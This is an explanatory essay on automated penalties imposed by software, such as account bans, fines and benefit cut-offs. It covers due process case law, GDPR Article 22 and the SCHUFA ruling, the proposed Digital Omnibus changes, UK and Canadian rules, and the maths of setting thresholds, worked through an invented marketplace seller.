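# Automated bans, fines and cut-offs: how software sanctions people, and what a fair appeal requires

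## What an automated sanction is and what a fair procedure requires

An automated sanction is a penalty that software triggers against a person, such as a ban, a fine, a debt claim, or the loss of a benefit or of work. Online platforms, delivery companies, banks, shops and public agencies all impose these penalties, often before any employee has looked at the facts. They use software because it can check every listing, payment or claim at any hour and at almost no cost per case, which no staff could do. But a mistaken penalty takes effect as fast as a correct one, and the person who receives it then has to find out what happened and get it reversed.

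In an invented example, Marta restores old radios and sells them through an online marketplace, which brings in most of her income. One evening she uploads photographs of a radio with a famous maker's badge. During the night the marketplace's software scans new listings for counterfeits (detection) and gives hers a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set the system to act on scores above a threshold of 0.90, so it treats the listing as a counterfeit (decision), closes her account permanently and withholds €2,300 from earlier sales (penalty). At 02:14 she gets an email saying she has broken the marketplace's policies (notice). In the morning she fills in a form and attaches the invoice for the radio (appeal). Nine days later an employee reads her appeal, reopens the account and releases the money (remedy), but she gets no compensation for the nine days.

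These stages can fail independently. The detection was wrong if the radio is genuine. If the radio is a fake that Marta bought in good faith, the detection was right, but permanent closure may still be too heavy a penalty for one listing. The email mentions only "policies", so she has to guess what to prove. Marta guessed well and attached the invoice, but another seller might guess badly, and a better detector would not fix that.

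### Who decides, and when

Software can decide with no person involved before or after. Platforms remove spam accounts in bulk this way, and some web shops refuse orders that look fraudulent and give the customer no one to complain to. In public agencies, the design of a form can determine the decision. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law-review article on automation in American government, describes Florida's online application for public assistance. In 2005 its menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. People could apply only online, so caseworkers could not overrule what was in effect a refusal.

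In a common alternative, software decides and a person may review the decision later. Marta's marketplace works this way, as does a ride-hailing company that suspends a driver after a failed identity check, or a bank that blocks a card until the customer calls. Citron gives an example from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. If a state normally covered ten units of a service and a clinic billed for twelve, the system paid for ten without checking whether the case was exceptional. The clinic could then request a review. Because the penalty applies first and a person looks at the case only if somebody asks, mistakes against people who do not appeal stay in place.

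Software may also only recommend an outcome and leave the decision to a person. Banks commonly have analysts review alerts about suspicious payments, and a shop guard may decide whether to act on a face-recognition alert. In Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, benefits systems calculated a recommended result and an eligibility worker issued the final decision. Citron doubted that this arrangement, the safest on paper, differed much from full automation in practice, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendations.

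One organisation can use all of these at once. A marketplace might close accounts outright above a score of 0.99, suspend sellers between 0.90 and 0.99 with a right of appeal, and send cases between 0.70 and 0.90 to an employee. Whether a company "uses automated decisions" therefore depends on the penalty and the score.

### How the software finds a violation

The oldest kind of automated sanction applies fixed rules. A programmer writes the policy as conditions (three complaints within thirty days, suspend the seller), and the program checks whether each case matches them. It computes no score, and the threshold is a count. Anyone who can read the conditions can check them, which is an advantage over the kinds described below. The weak point is the translation of legal language into code. American law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions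 that referred to other exceptions, which referred to more. Citron observes that a programmer may be tempted to write the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

Data matching compares two or more databases and estimates whether two records belong to the same person. Marta could lose her account because a banned seller has the same name and year of birth. The US government's Federal Parent Locator Service compares child-support orders with records of new employees to find parents who owe money, and it has confused people with similar names. In one case Citron reports, the system attached a $206,000 debt to the wrong man, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. A match can also identify the right person but rely on incorrect facts if one of the databases is out of date.

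Matching against known files finds copies of pictures, videos and documents that people have already judged forbidden. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each upload and looks it up in a list. With an exact hash, changing a single pixel produces an entirely different code, so the software misses the copy. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes, and count two codes as a match if they differ in only a few places. Allowing more differences catches more cropped or recoloured copies, but also more innocent look-alikes. The method can't find new forbidden material, and if somebody put a harmless picture on the list by mistake, the software flags everyone who uploads it.

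Trained classifiers can assess material nobody has seen before. Developers collect examples that people have labelled, say as counterfeit or genuine, and adjust a statistical model until its output fits the labels. They can then use the model to score new listings. Marta's 0.93 reflects a resemblance to past examples rather than a readable rule, and it isn't necessarily the probability of a violation. A classifier trained on inaccurate labels reproduces their mistakes. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, cites a Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired so few annotators who spoke the languages.

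The newest kind is a language model that applies a written policy. The operator gives the model the policy in ordinary words, along with a listing or message, and asks whether the listing or message violates the policy. The operator can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model, and the model can take in context that a hash or a simple classifier would miss. But small changes in wording, or a new version of the model, can change the result for the same case. The model will also generate an explanation on request, but this may not reflect what produced the verdict, even though it resembles the reasons an official would give.

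### The elements of due process

People were asking what someone facing a sanction is owed long before computers existed. In American constitutional law, the answer is due process, the fair procedure that government owes someone whose life, liberty or property it means to take. It usually includes notice, reasons, a chance to answer, an impartial decider and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) shows how much a fair procedure can require. The plaintiffs were New York City residents on welfare. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with them, then recommended termination to a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review and could add a written statement. If that official upheld the decision, the payments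 stopped at once. Recipients could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only after that, with back payment if they won.

This procedure is generous compared with an overnight account closure, but the Court still found it unconstitutional. Recipients could not appear before the official who made the decision or question the witnesses against them. The Court did not consider written statements an adequate substitute, because many recipients could not write effectively and a written statement cannot respond to whatever the official turns out to think important. Much the same applies to an appeal form with one text box. The caseworker could not speak for the recipient either, because the caseworker had gathered the evidence for the other side.

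The hearing had to come before the cut-off because someone with no other income may have nothing to live on during the dispute, and having to find food and rent money makes it harder to fight the case. The U.S. Supreme Court required timely notice with detailed reasons, an oral hearing, permission to bring a lawyer, a decision based only on the rules and the evidence at that hearing, a short statement of the reasons and evidence, and a decider who had taken no part in the decision under review. It did not require a full trial. Agencies made these requirements routine. Under the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Legal Aspects Manual*, for example, staff mail written notice at least ten days before the action.

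New York objected to the cost, arguing that most people accept a termination without challenge, so hearings beforehand waste staff time, and that money paid to ineligible people in the meantime could mostly not be recovered. The majority conceded that the state would probably never get the money back, but thought the recipient's interest clearly outweighed the state's. Justice Black, dissenting, replied that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed, in some cases to outright frauds. He also complained that when the Court decides by weighing interests, no one can tell how it will decide the next case.

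It fell the other way six years later. Eldridge, the claimant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), received federal disability benefits, and the question was whether he too could demand an evidentiary hearing before they stopped. The Court held that he could not. Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, and the evidence consisted largely of doctors' written reports, so a hearing after the cut-off was enough. To reach this result the Court set out three factors, which American courts still use:

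1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The reasoning roughly follows an inequality, though courts do not calculate it. Let V be the harm a wrong decision does to the person, d the amount by which an extra safeguard lowers the chance of one, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is required if d × V is greater than C. A large V explains the result in *Goldberg*, while a smaller V and a small d explain *Mathews*.

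### When the rule is in the code

Both cases assume that everyone knows the rule and that only its application is in dispute. Citron's main argument is that automation removes this assumption. Under American administrative law, an agency that acts against someone because of that person's own circumstances must give them an individual hearing. An agency that makes a general rule doesn't have to hold hearings, but it usually has to publish the proposal and consider public comments. Citron argues that automated systems do both things at once and escape the safeguards of both. Programmers have to interpret a rule to turn it into code, and where the code departs from the rule, the code decides the cases, even though the public never had a chance to comment on it. If there is a hearing, the officer tends to presume that the computer got it right.

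Citron's chief evidence is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One of them refused Medicaid to people who had breast or cervical cancer if they earned or owned too much, although no law set such limits. Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her food stamps, but the system does not. The caseworker may have entered the stay with her sister wrongly, a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives, or the result may come from a question in the program about whether she was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy called for. She cannot find out which, because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. She is owed a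 hearing if the facts were wrong, but if the rule was wrong, the public should have had a say before it took effect.

One objection is that caseworkers made unofficial policy long before there was software, as Citron notes, and that a faulty rule in a program is at least faulty in the same way for everyone, so one repair corrects it everywhere. Another is that Colorado's system was unusually bad, launched statewide after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties, so it shows that such failures can happen, not that they are common. But a milder failure might never have been discovered. The argument also applies beyond fixed rules. Somebody at Marta's marketplace set the threshold at 0.90, and at 0.95 she would have kept her account. That threshold is a policy for every seller on the site, even if nobody there thinks of it as one.

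The same feature changes the *Mathews* balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would charge $200,000 to examine the software that decides benefits claims, that a wrong decision costs each claimant $3,000, and that the inquiry has an even chance of exposing and correcting the fault. For one claimant the expected gain is $1,500, and a court would refuse to order the inquiry. If the same fault affects 4,000 people, the expected gain is $6 million. Citron therefore wants courts to count every case the program will decide, since the expert is paid once and applying the correction to further cases costs almost nothing. This seems right, and nothing in the three factors rules it out, but the gain depends on the agency fixing the program. Colorado did not remove the unlawful limits for cancer patients until March 2007, almost two years after a newspaper reported the problem.

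### Private firms

Marta cannot use any of this against the marketplace. The Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022) explains that the amendment, the source of the due process rule in *Goldberg*, restricts government bodies and not private parties. The federal government's constitutional duties do not bind private parties either. A company that closes an account overnight without a hearing does not violate the Constitution, no matter how much the customer depends on the account.

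One can defend this on the grounds that a firm is normally free to choose its customers, and a rejected customer can go elsewhere. The defence weakens when customers have few alternatives or depend on the account for a living, because they are then close to the position that persuaded the Court in *Goldberg*. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people experience large platforms as public authorities and judge them as such, asking for reasons they can follow and a credible review. Firms have responded by copying courts, with written rules, appeals and even outside review boards. Abiri thinks this can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why the firm should have such power in the first place.

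Voluntary standards include some elements of due process. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation, would allow companies to suspend accounts automatically only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process, according to EFF. The principles don't quantify "sufficiently high", and companies can't be taken to court for ignoring them. Enforceable duties for a penalty like Marta's have to come from a contract or legislation. In the European Union, the general data protection law (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions by both companies and public authorities.

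## Deciding whether software may decide alone

If Marta lives in the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR determines whether the marketplace may let software alone decide to close her account. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about someone. The article protects only human beings, so Marta can rely on it as a sole trader, but a limited company selling the same radios cannot.

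### The elements of Article 22

There has to be a decision, a term the EU Court of Justice interprets broadly. Closing an account, demanding money and stopping a payment all count, and a temporary suspension can too. If software only sorts cases for an employee to review, that is not normally a decision, though the Court has held that even a score can be one in some circumstances.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. A company cannot escape the article by having an employee click "confirm" on everything the software proposes. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, said in its 2018 guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Nobody looked at Marta's case before the closure, so the closure was solely automated. An employee read her appeal nine days later, but that review can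 only count as a safeguard.

The effect has to be serious enough. A fine, a debt claim, the loss of a benefit and the end of a contract all change someone's legal position. For other effects, the factors in the guidelines are how much the decision changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. Losing the account that brings in most of one's income should qualify, while having one post hidden for a day almost certainly doesn't. Closing a hobbyist's account that has no sales is a harder case, because it ends a contract but does the hobbyist very little harm.

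If a decision meets all these conditions, software may still take it alone where:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. An organisation may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

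Consent is a poor basis for penalties. It has to be free, and a seller who must accept the marketplace's terms to earn a living has little choice. She could also withdraw it as soon as she expected trouble. A private company will therefore usually argue that the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Under the guidelines, it is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by effective but less intrusive means. Marta's marketplace could have hidden the listing overnight and let an employee decide about the account in the morning. The marketplace might reply that it closes thousands of accounts a day, and the guidelines accept that volume can make routine human involvement impractical. That argument is much stronger for newly created spam accounts than for a seller with years of ordinary sales.

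### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans decisions by software alone or only lets people object to them. The article describes a "right" and stands among rights that people have to exercise, such as the right to object to the use of their data. This suggests that software may decide alone until somebody complains. But the exceptions would then make little sense, since a company would not need a person's explicit consent for something it may do anyway until she objects. The Working Party therefore treated the article as a general prohibition. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also describes current law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

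The difference matters most for people who never complain. Suppose a platform lets software close 10,000 accounts, and 300 of the owners object. If Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, the platform has to reconsider 300 cases. If it is a prohibition, the platform needs an exception for all 10,000, and a regulator can fine it even if no owner complains.

The EU Court of Justice answered the question in December 2023, in a case mainly about another issue. SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency, sells companies a score for how likely a person is to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which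 it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged that refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could fall under Article 22.

The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to the referring court in Wiesbaden, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The scoring agency would then escape Article 22 of the GDPR, and the loan applicant could not get an explanation from the lender,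 which does not know how the agency arrived at the score. The Court also stated that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, and that a person does not have to invoke it for a breach to exist.

This matters for any company that buys or sells fraud flags, identity checks or risk scores. Suppose the marketplace has no detector, buys the 0.93 score from a vendor and closes every account above 0.90. Because the marketplace draws strongly on the score to end a contract, the vendor is also making an automated decision and has to justify it, although it has never dealt with Marta. The judgment concerned credit scores, and a court might treat a counterfeit flag differently, but the reasoning is easy to apply to both.

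The Court gave no figure for "strongly". The obvious evidence is how often the buyer departs from the score. If employees overrule one flag in five after looking at invoices and sales history, the vendor can plausibly argue that they make the decisions. That argument will be hard to make if they overrule one in a thousand, even if the flags are accurate. Buyers should record how often employees overrule flags before anyone asks, and agree in the contract who will respond to people who contest a flag.

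### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposed text began by permitting decisions based solely on automated processing in the same three cases as before, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Commission also wanted a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so the article would no longer rule out automation on the ground that an employee could have made the decision.

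The amendment needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The Council's first draft was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February. In March the digital-rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this first compromise had dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. But part of the proposal returned in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May. This draft restored the "right not to be subject" but appears to have kept the Commission's clause on contracts. Its explanatory recital still allowed a company to automate a decision that a human could take, and added only that the company should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

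The governments were expected to agree at the end of June, but *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Czech business association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. The governments reached a common position on 21 October. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that this position keeps the current definition of personal data and changes the rules on access requests, breach notices and cookies. The firm does not mention automated decisions. The Council may have left Article 22 unchanged, or the firm may have thought other changes mattered more to its clients. A company hoping to rely on the looser contract test would need to check the wording in the Council's mandate, document ST 14756/26. The mandate is only a negotiating position and does not change anyone's rights.

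Parliament has not yet adopted its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), but the full Parliament could still depart from it. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules in general, while the centre-left wants to keep the existing rules and far-right groups increasingly oppose the package. Parliament's position is expected in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites the German news site netzpolitik.org. Parliament will then negotiate with the Council, and EU leaders hope to finish all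 their simplification packages by the end of 2027. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Another part of the package could affect companies that flag sellers for marketplaces. Lewis Silkin explains that the Council would add a provision on when pseudonymised data (data with the names removed) are personal data. The same record could be personal data for the marketplace but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying the seller. A vendor that scores such records might then argue that the GDPR, and with it the *SCHUFA* judgment, does not apply to its work. That argument would fail if the vendor handles the data on the marketplace's behalf, as its processor, because the data would then count as personal for both.

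### Whether to loosen the rule

The Commission's main argument is legal certainty, and its concern about the word "necessary" is reasonable. A human could make nearly any decision that a company now automates, just as bank clerks decided on loans and shop managers dealt with dishonest customers before software existed. If that made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. Companies also cannot be sure how much slower or more expensive the human alternative has to be before they may reject it.

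Supporters can add that under the Council's May draft, someone like Marta could still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the closure. If employees mostly accept what the computer recommends, as Citron suspected, a compulsory check before every decision would take a lot of work and correct few mistakes. The same employees might be more useful reviewing appeals, where the affected person has supplied new facts.

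EDRi objects in its position paper on the GDPR (2026) that the Commission would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the new necessity test would greatly widen companies' discretion. The first change could matter even though the list of permitted cases stays the same, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might be less strict about the conditions of a permission.

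The new necessity test is the larger change. If it no longer matters whether a person could do the job, the test does little to establish whether automation is needed. The Council's May recital compares automated solutions only with each other, leaving out the option of having a person decide. Marta's marketplace could then justify the overnight closure without explaining why an employee couldn't have reviewed the case in the morning.

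The remaining safeguards also help only people who use them, and many people whom software wrongly sanctions never appeal. This seems the best reason to keep a limit that applies before the decision. A narrower solution to the Commission's difficulty with "necessary" is to define when a human alternative is too slow or too expensive to count. The change would have little effect on public agencies, because they normally rely on an authorising law rather than a contract.

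### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom has already loosened its rule. It kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025, replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The government brought them into force on 5 February 2026.

A British organisation may now let software take most significant decisions alone, on nearly any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

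Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, where the organisation needs either explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a substantial public interest. The Act also created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the detection of crime, for which a company does not have to weigh its interest against the person's. A company that relies on one of these interests may not leave a significant decision to software alone. A British marketplace that wants software alone to close accounts for suspected fraud therefore needs a different legal ground.

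Under British law, the marketplace could close Marta's account automatically overnight if it used ordinary sales data, relied on the usual balancing of interests and offered her the safeguards. Under EU law, it would first have to show that the automated closure was necessary for the contract.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does not determine whether software may decide alone. It imposes duties on those who build and use AI systems, and the heaviest apply to uses that it lists as high-risk. Several of these involve sanctions:

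- systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits;
- systems that affect the terms or termination of work, or monitor and evaluate workers;
- systems that detect cheating in exams;
- remote biometric identification, such as a shop camera that compares faces with a watchlist;
- some police uses, including the assessment of evidence.

The list does not cover moderation on social media and marketplaces. It also leaves out the detection of financial fraud, which the Act expressly exempts from the entry on credit scoring. A selfie check that only confirms a driver's identity falls outside the biometric entry, but it may come under the entry on work if a failed check ends the driver's access to jobs.

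The Act also covers only AI systems, meaning software that infers how to produce its outputs. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Colorado's faulty benefits system. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both kinds of software, because a decision made by a simple list of conditions is as automated as one made by a trained model.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation, records that the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026 and that it took effect on 27 July. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those listed above, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* had reported the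 same dates from the Council's earlier negotiating position. Human oversight is one of the postponed duties, but an agency that uses a trained model to stop benefits must comply with the GDPR in the meantime.

### Safeguards by impact in Canada

Article 22 either applies to a decision or does not, whereas Canada's federal government assigns each system to one of four levels. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, applies to federal departments but not to companies or provinces. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a percentage that determines the system's level.

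| Level | Score | Typical effect | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Slight, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A human takes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A human takes the final decision |

Other duties also increase with the level, such as review by qualified experts and the amount of explanation people receive. A department can therefore spend less on a system that sorts routine forms than on one that can end somebody's income.

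Departments score themselves, which is the weak point. They also earn points for precautions such as consultation and data checks, and a department that earns at least 80% of these points has its impact score reduced by 15%. A system that starts at 56%, which is level III, would then drop to about 48%, which is level II, where no human has to take the final decision. The precautions may well make mistakes less likely, but they don't make it less serious for a person to lose a benefit by mistake. Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least check how a system reached its level.

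### Three cases

The table applies the European rules to a permanent social media ban, a fine based on a camera image and a stopped benefit. In each case, software acts without anyone looking at the facts first.

| | Social media ban | Camera fine | Stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the closure | Yes, the demand for payment | Yes, the end of payments |
| Is the effect serious enough? | Clearly, if the person earns money through the account; otherwise open to dispute | Yes, a legal duty to pay | Yes, the loss of a legal entitlement |
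| Which EU law applies? | GDPR | GDPR, or Directive 2016/680 if the penalty is criminal | GDPR |
| What could permit it? | Necessity for the contract | A law with safeguards | A law with safeguards |
| High-risk under the AI Act? | No | Usually not | Yes, if the software is an AI system |
| What can a reversal restore? | The account, but perhaps not the audience | The money | The money, but not a lost home |

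Whether software may decide alone is less certain for bans than for fines or cut-offs. A platform that removes a newly created spam account can argue that it could not run the service without automated removals. If it bans a musician with ten years of recordings and followers on the site, it would have to explain why a temporary restriction and review by an employee would not have been enough.

For the camera fine, the first step is to establish which law applies. The Council's May draft notes that Directive 2016/680 governs the use of personal data by competent authorities to prosecute criminal offences or carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 of that directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Neither a contract nor consent can replace that law. A traffic fine may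 count as criminal even if the country that imposes it calls it administrative. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice treated Latvian penalty points for driving offences as data on criminal offences, although Latvia classed the offences as administrative. A city that fines drivers automatically should therefore make sure its authorising law satisfies both regimes.

A benefits agency also needs a law that authorises the automated decision and contains safeguards, so a general power to run the benefits system may not be enough. If a caseworker reviews the file and can really refuse the cut-off, Article 22 does not apply. The agency then has to be able to show that caseworkers do refuse.

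### When to act first and review later

Even where the law permits a solely automated sanction, the organisation can impose it at once or wait for a review. The choice depends on how urgent the case is, how much of the damage a later reversal could undo, how serious the violation and the penalty are, and how many cases there are. These considerations resemble the *Mathews* factors, but here they determine whether the sanction or the review comes first.

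An organisation can decide whether to sanction someone before a review by comparing the expected harm of waiting with that of acting first. Let p be the probability that the person broke the rule, t the number of days until the review, h the daily harm if a real violation continues, w the daily harm to an innocent person under the sanction, and L the harm to that person that no reversal can repair. The expected harm is p × h × t from waiting and (1 − p) × (w × t + L) from acting first. The organisation should act first if the second figure is smaller.

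Suppose that four out of five listings like Marta's are counterfeit, that a counterfeit listing does €20 of harm a day, and that an innocent seller loses €80 a day while her account is closed, plus €300 from customers who never return. If the review takes nine days, waiting for it costs 0.8 × 20 × 9 = €144 on average and closing the account first costs 0.2 × (80 × 9 + 300) = €204, so the marketplace should wait. Without the €300 of permanent damage, the two would cost the same. If an employee could review the case within a day, waiting would cost €16 and closing first would cost €76.

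The marketplace could also hide the one listing and leave the account open. An innocent seller might then lose €5 a day but no customers, so acting first costs 0.2 × 5 × 9 = €9. Hiding the listing prevents the same harm from it as closing the account. When a mild, reversible measure stops the violation, software can usually impose it at once and leave the permanent penalty until someone has looked at the case.

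Urgency can still justify a heavy measure. If a thief has taken over an account and is emptying its owner's balance, h may be thousands of euros an hour, and the bank should block the account before anyone reviews it. A severe penalty is a reason to wait, as in *Goldberg*, even when the violation is serious enough to be a reason to act quickly. The calculation also counts a euro lost by a company the same as a euro lost by someone without savings, so it is a poor guide for decisions about benefits unless the agency gives much more weight to the recipient's loss.

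Companies most often cite volume as their reason for letting software act before a person reviews the case. A platform that removes a million spam accounts a day cannot have people check each one first. But even if only one removal in a thousand is wrong, 1,000 people a day lose their accounts by mistake. If they all appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, the platform needs about 21 full-time employees to handle them, and more for the spammers who also appeal. A company that cites volume as its reason for acting first should be prepared to pay for those employees.

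## Setting the threshold and measuring the errors

A platform that lets software sanction people before a human reviews the case needs to know how many of those sanctions are wrong. Testing the detector isn't enough to find out, because the number also depends on how rare violations are. A detector that rarely misjudges an account can still get many innocent people banned if nearly everyone it checks is innocent.

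### The base rate

Suppose a platform has 1 billion accounts, of which 1 in 2,000 is abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, and the platform bans every account it flags. There are 500,000 abusive accounts, so 450,000 bans are correct. The remaining 999.5 million accounts produce about 100,000 wrongful bans. Precision, the share of banned accounts that broke the rules, is 82%. If only 1 account in 20,000 is abusive, the same detector produces more wrongful bans than correct ones.

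| | 1 in 2,000 abusive | 1 in 20,000 abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct bans | 450,000 | 45,000 |
| Wrongful bans | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 82% | 31% |

Let b be the base rate (the share of all accounts that are abusive), d the share of abusive accounts the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent accounts it flags. Then

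precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

When violations are rare, precision depends mostly on how the base rate b compares with the false positive rate f. With a base rate of 1 in 20,000 and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, even a detector that caught every abusive account would wrongly ban two accounts for each one it correctly banned. To reach 99% precision at the higher base rate, the platform would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 220,000.

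Overall accuracy, the share of all accounts that the system treats correctly, hides this. In the first column it is 99.985%, only slightly above the 99.95% that a platform would score by never banning anyone. In the second column, banning nobody would be more accurate than using the system, with 50,000 mistakes instead of about 105,000.

The platform doesn't know the base rate in advance, but it can estimate it by having people check a random sample of accounts. If 1 in 2,000 accounts is abusive, a sample of 10,000 will contain only about five abusive accounts, and could easily contain two or nine. The rate also changes. If bans drive abusers away, precision falls even though the detector works as well as before, so a platform that tested its system during a wave of abuse should test it again afterwards.

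The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per listing or per account. Marta's marketplace scans listings but closes accounts. If the software wrongly flags 1 genuine listing in 10,000, a seller who uploads 500 a year has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful flag that year, assuming the mistakes are independent. But the mistakes probably cluster, so that most sellers are never wrongly flagged and a few, such as people who sell restored radios with famous badges, are wrongly flagged repeatedly.

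### From costs to a threshold

A lower threshold catches more violations and sanctions more innocent people, so the right level depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a person broke the rule, C_FP the cost of a wrongful ban and C_FN the cost of missing a violation. Banning does harm only if the person is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Banning is the cheaper choice when

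p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the platform should ban only above 0.90, the threshold it used when it closed Marta's account. Any threshold implies such a ratio. At 0.99, a wrongful ban would have to be 99 times as bad as a missed violation, and at 0.50 the two would be equally bad. Someone who chooses 0.90 because it is a round number is still treating a wrongful ban as nine times as bad.

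A wrongful ban mostly hurts the banned person, while a missed counterfeit hurts buyers and the brand. A company that counts only its own losses may set C_FP close to the fees it earns from one seller, which would give a much lower threshold than Marta would accept. The harm from each error also varies with the violation and the penalty, so a single threshold is almost certainly wrong for most combinations of the two. For example, hiding a listing can start at a lower score than closing an account.

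When a violation is very harmful, the formula can set the threshold so low that the platform would ban people who are probably innocent. If a missed violation has a weight of 36 and a wrongful ban still has a weight of 9, the threshold falls to 0.20. A threshold that low can be defensible for a short block that protects others, as when a bank freezes a card. It is much harder to defend for a permanent ban, which treats the person as guilty and may count against them elsewhere. A platform could set a minimum probability for such penalties, whatever threshold the formula gives, and use temporary measures below it.

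### Human review as a third option

The platform can also pay a person to review the case. Suppose the review is always right and costs 0.3, including the harm done while the case waits. The platform should then choose whichever of the three options costs least.

| Probability of a violation | Leave alone | Ban | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.20 | 0.30 | Leave alone |
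| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Review |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Ban |

Leaving the person alone has a lower expected loss than a review when p is below 0.30. Banning has a lower expected loss than a review when 9 × (1 − p) is less than 0.3, which means p is above about 0.97. Cases in between, including Marta's at 0.93, should go to a reviewer. Her marketplace's threshold would have been right if the company could only ban or ignore people, but her appeal later showed that it had an employee available to review cases, so the threshold was too low.

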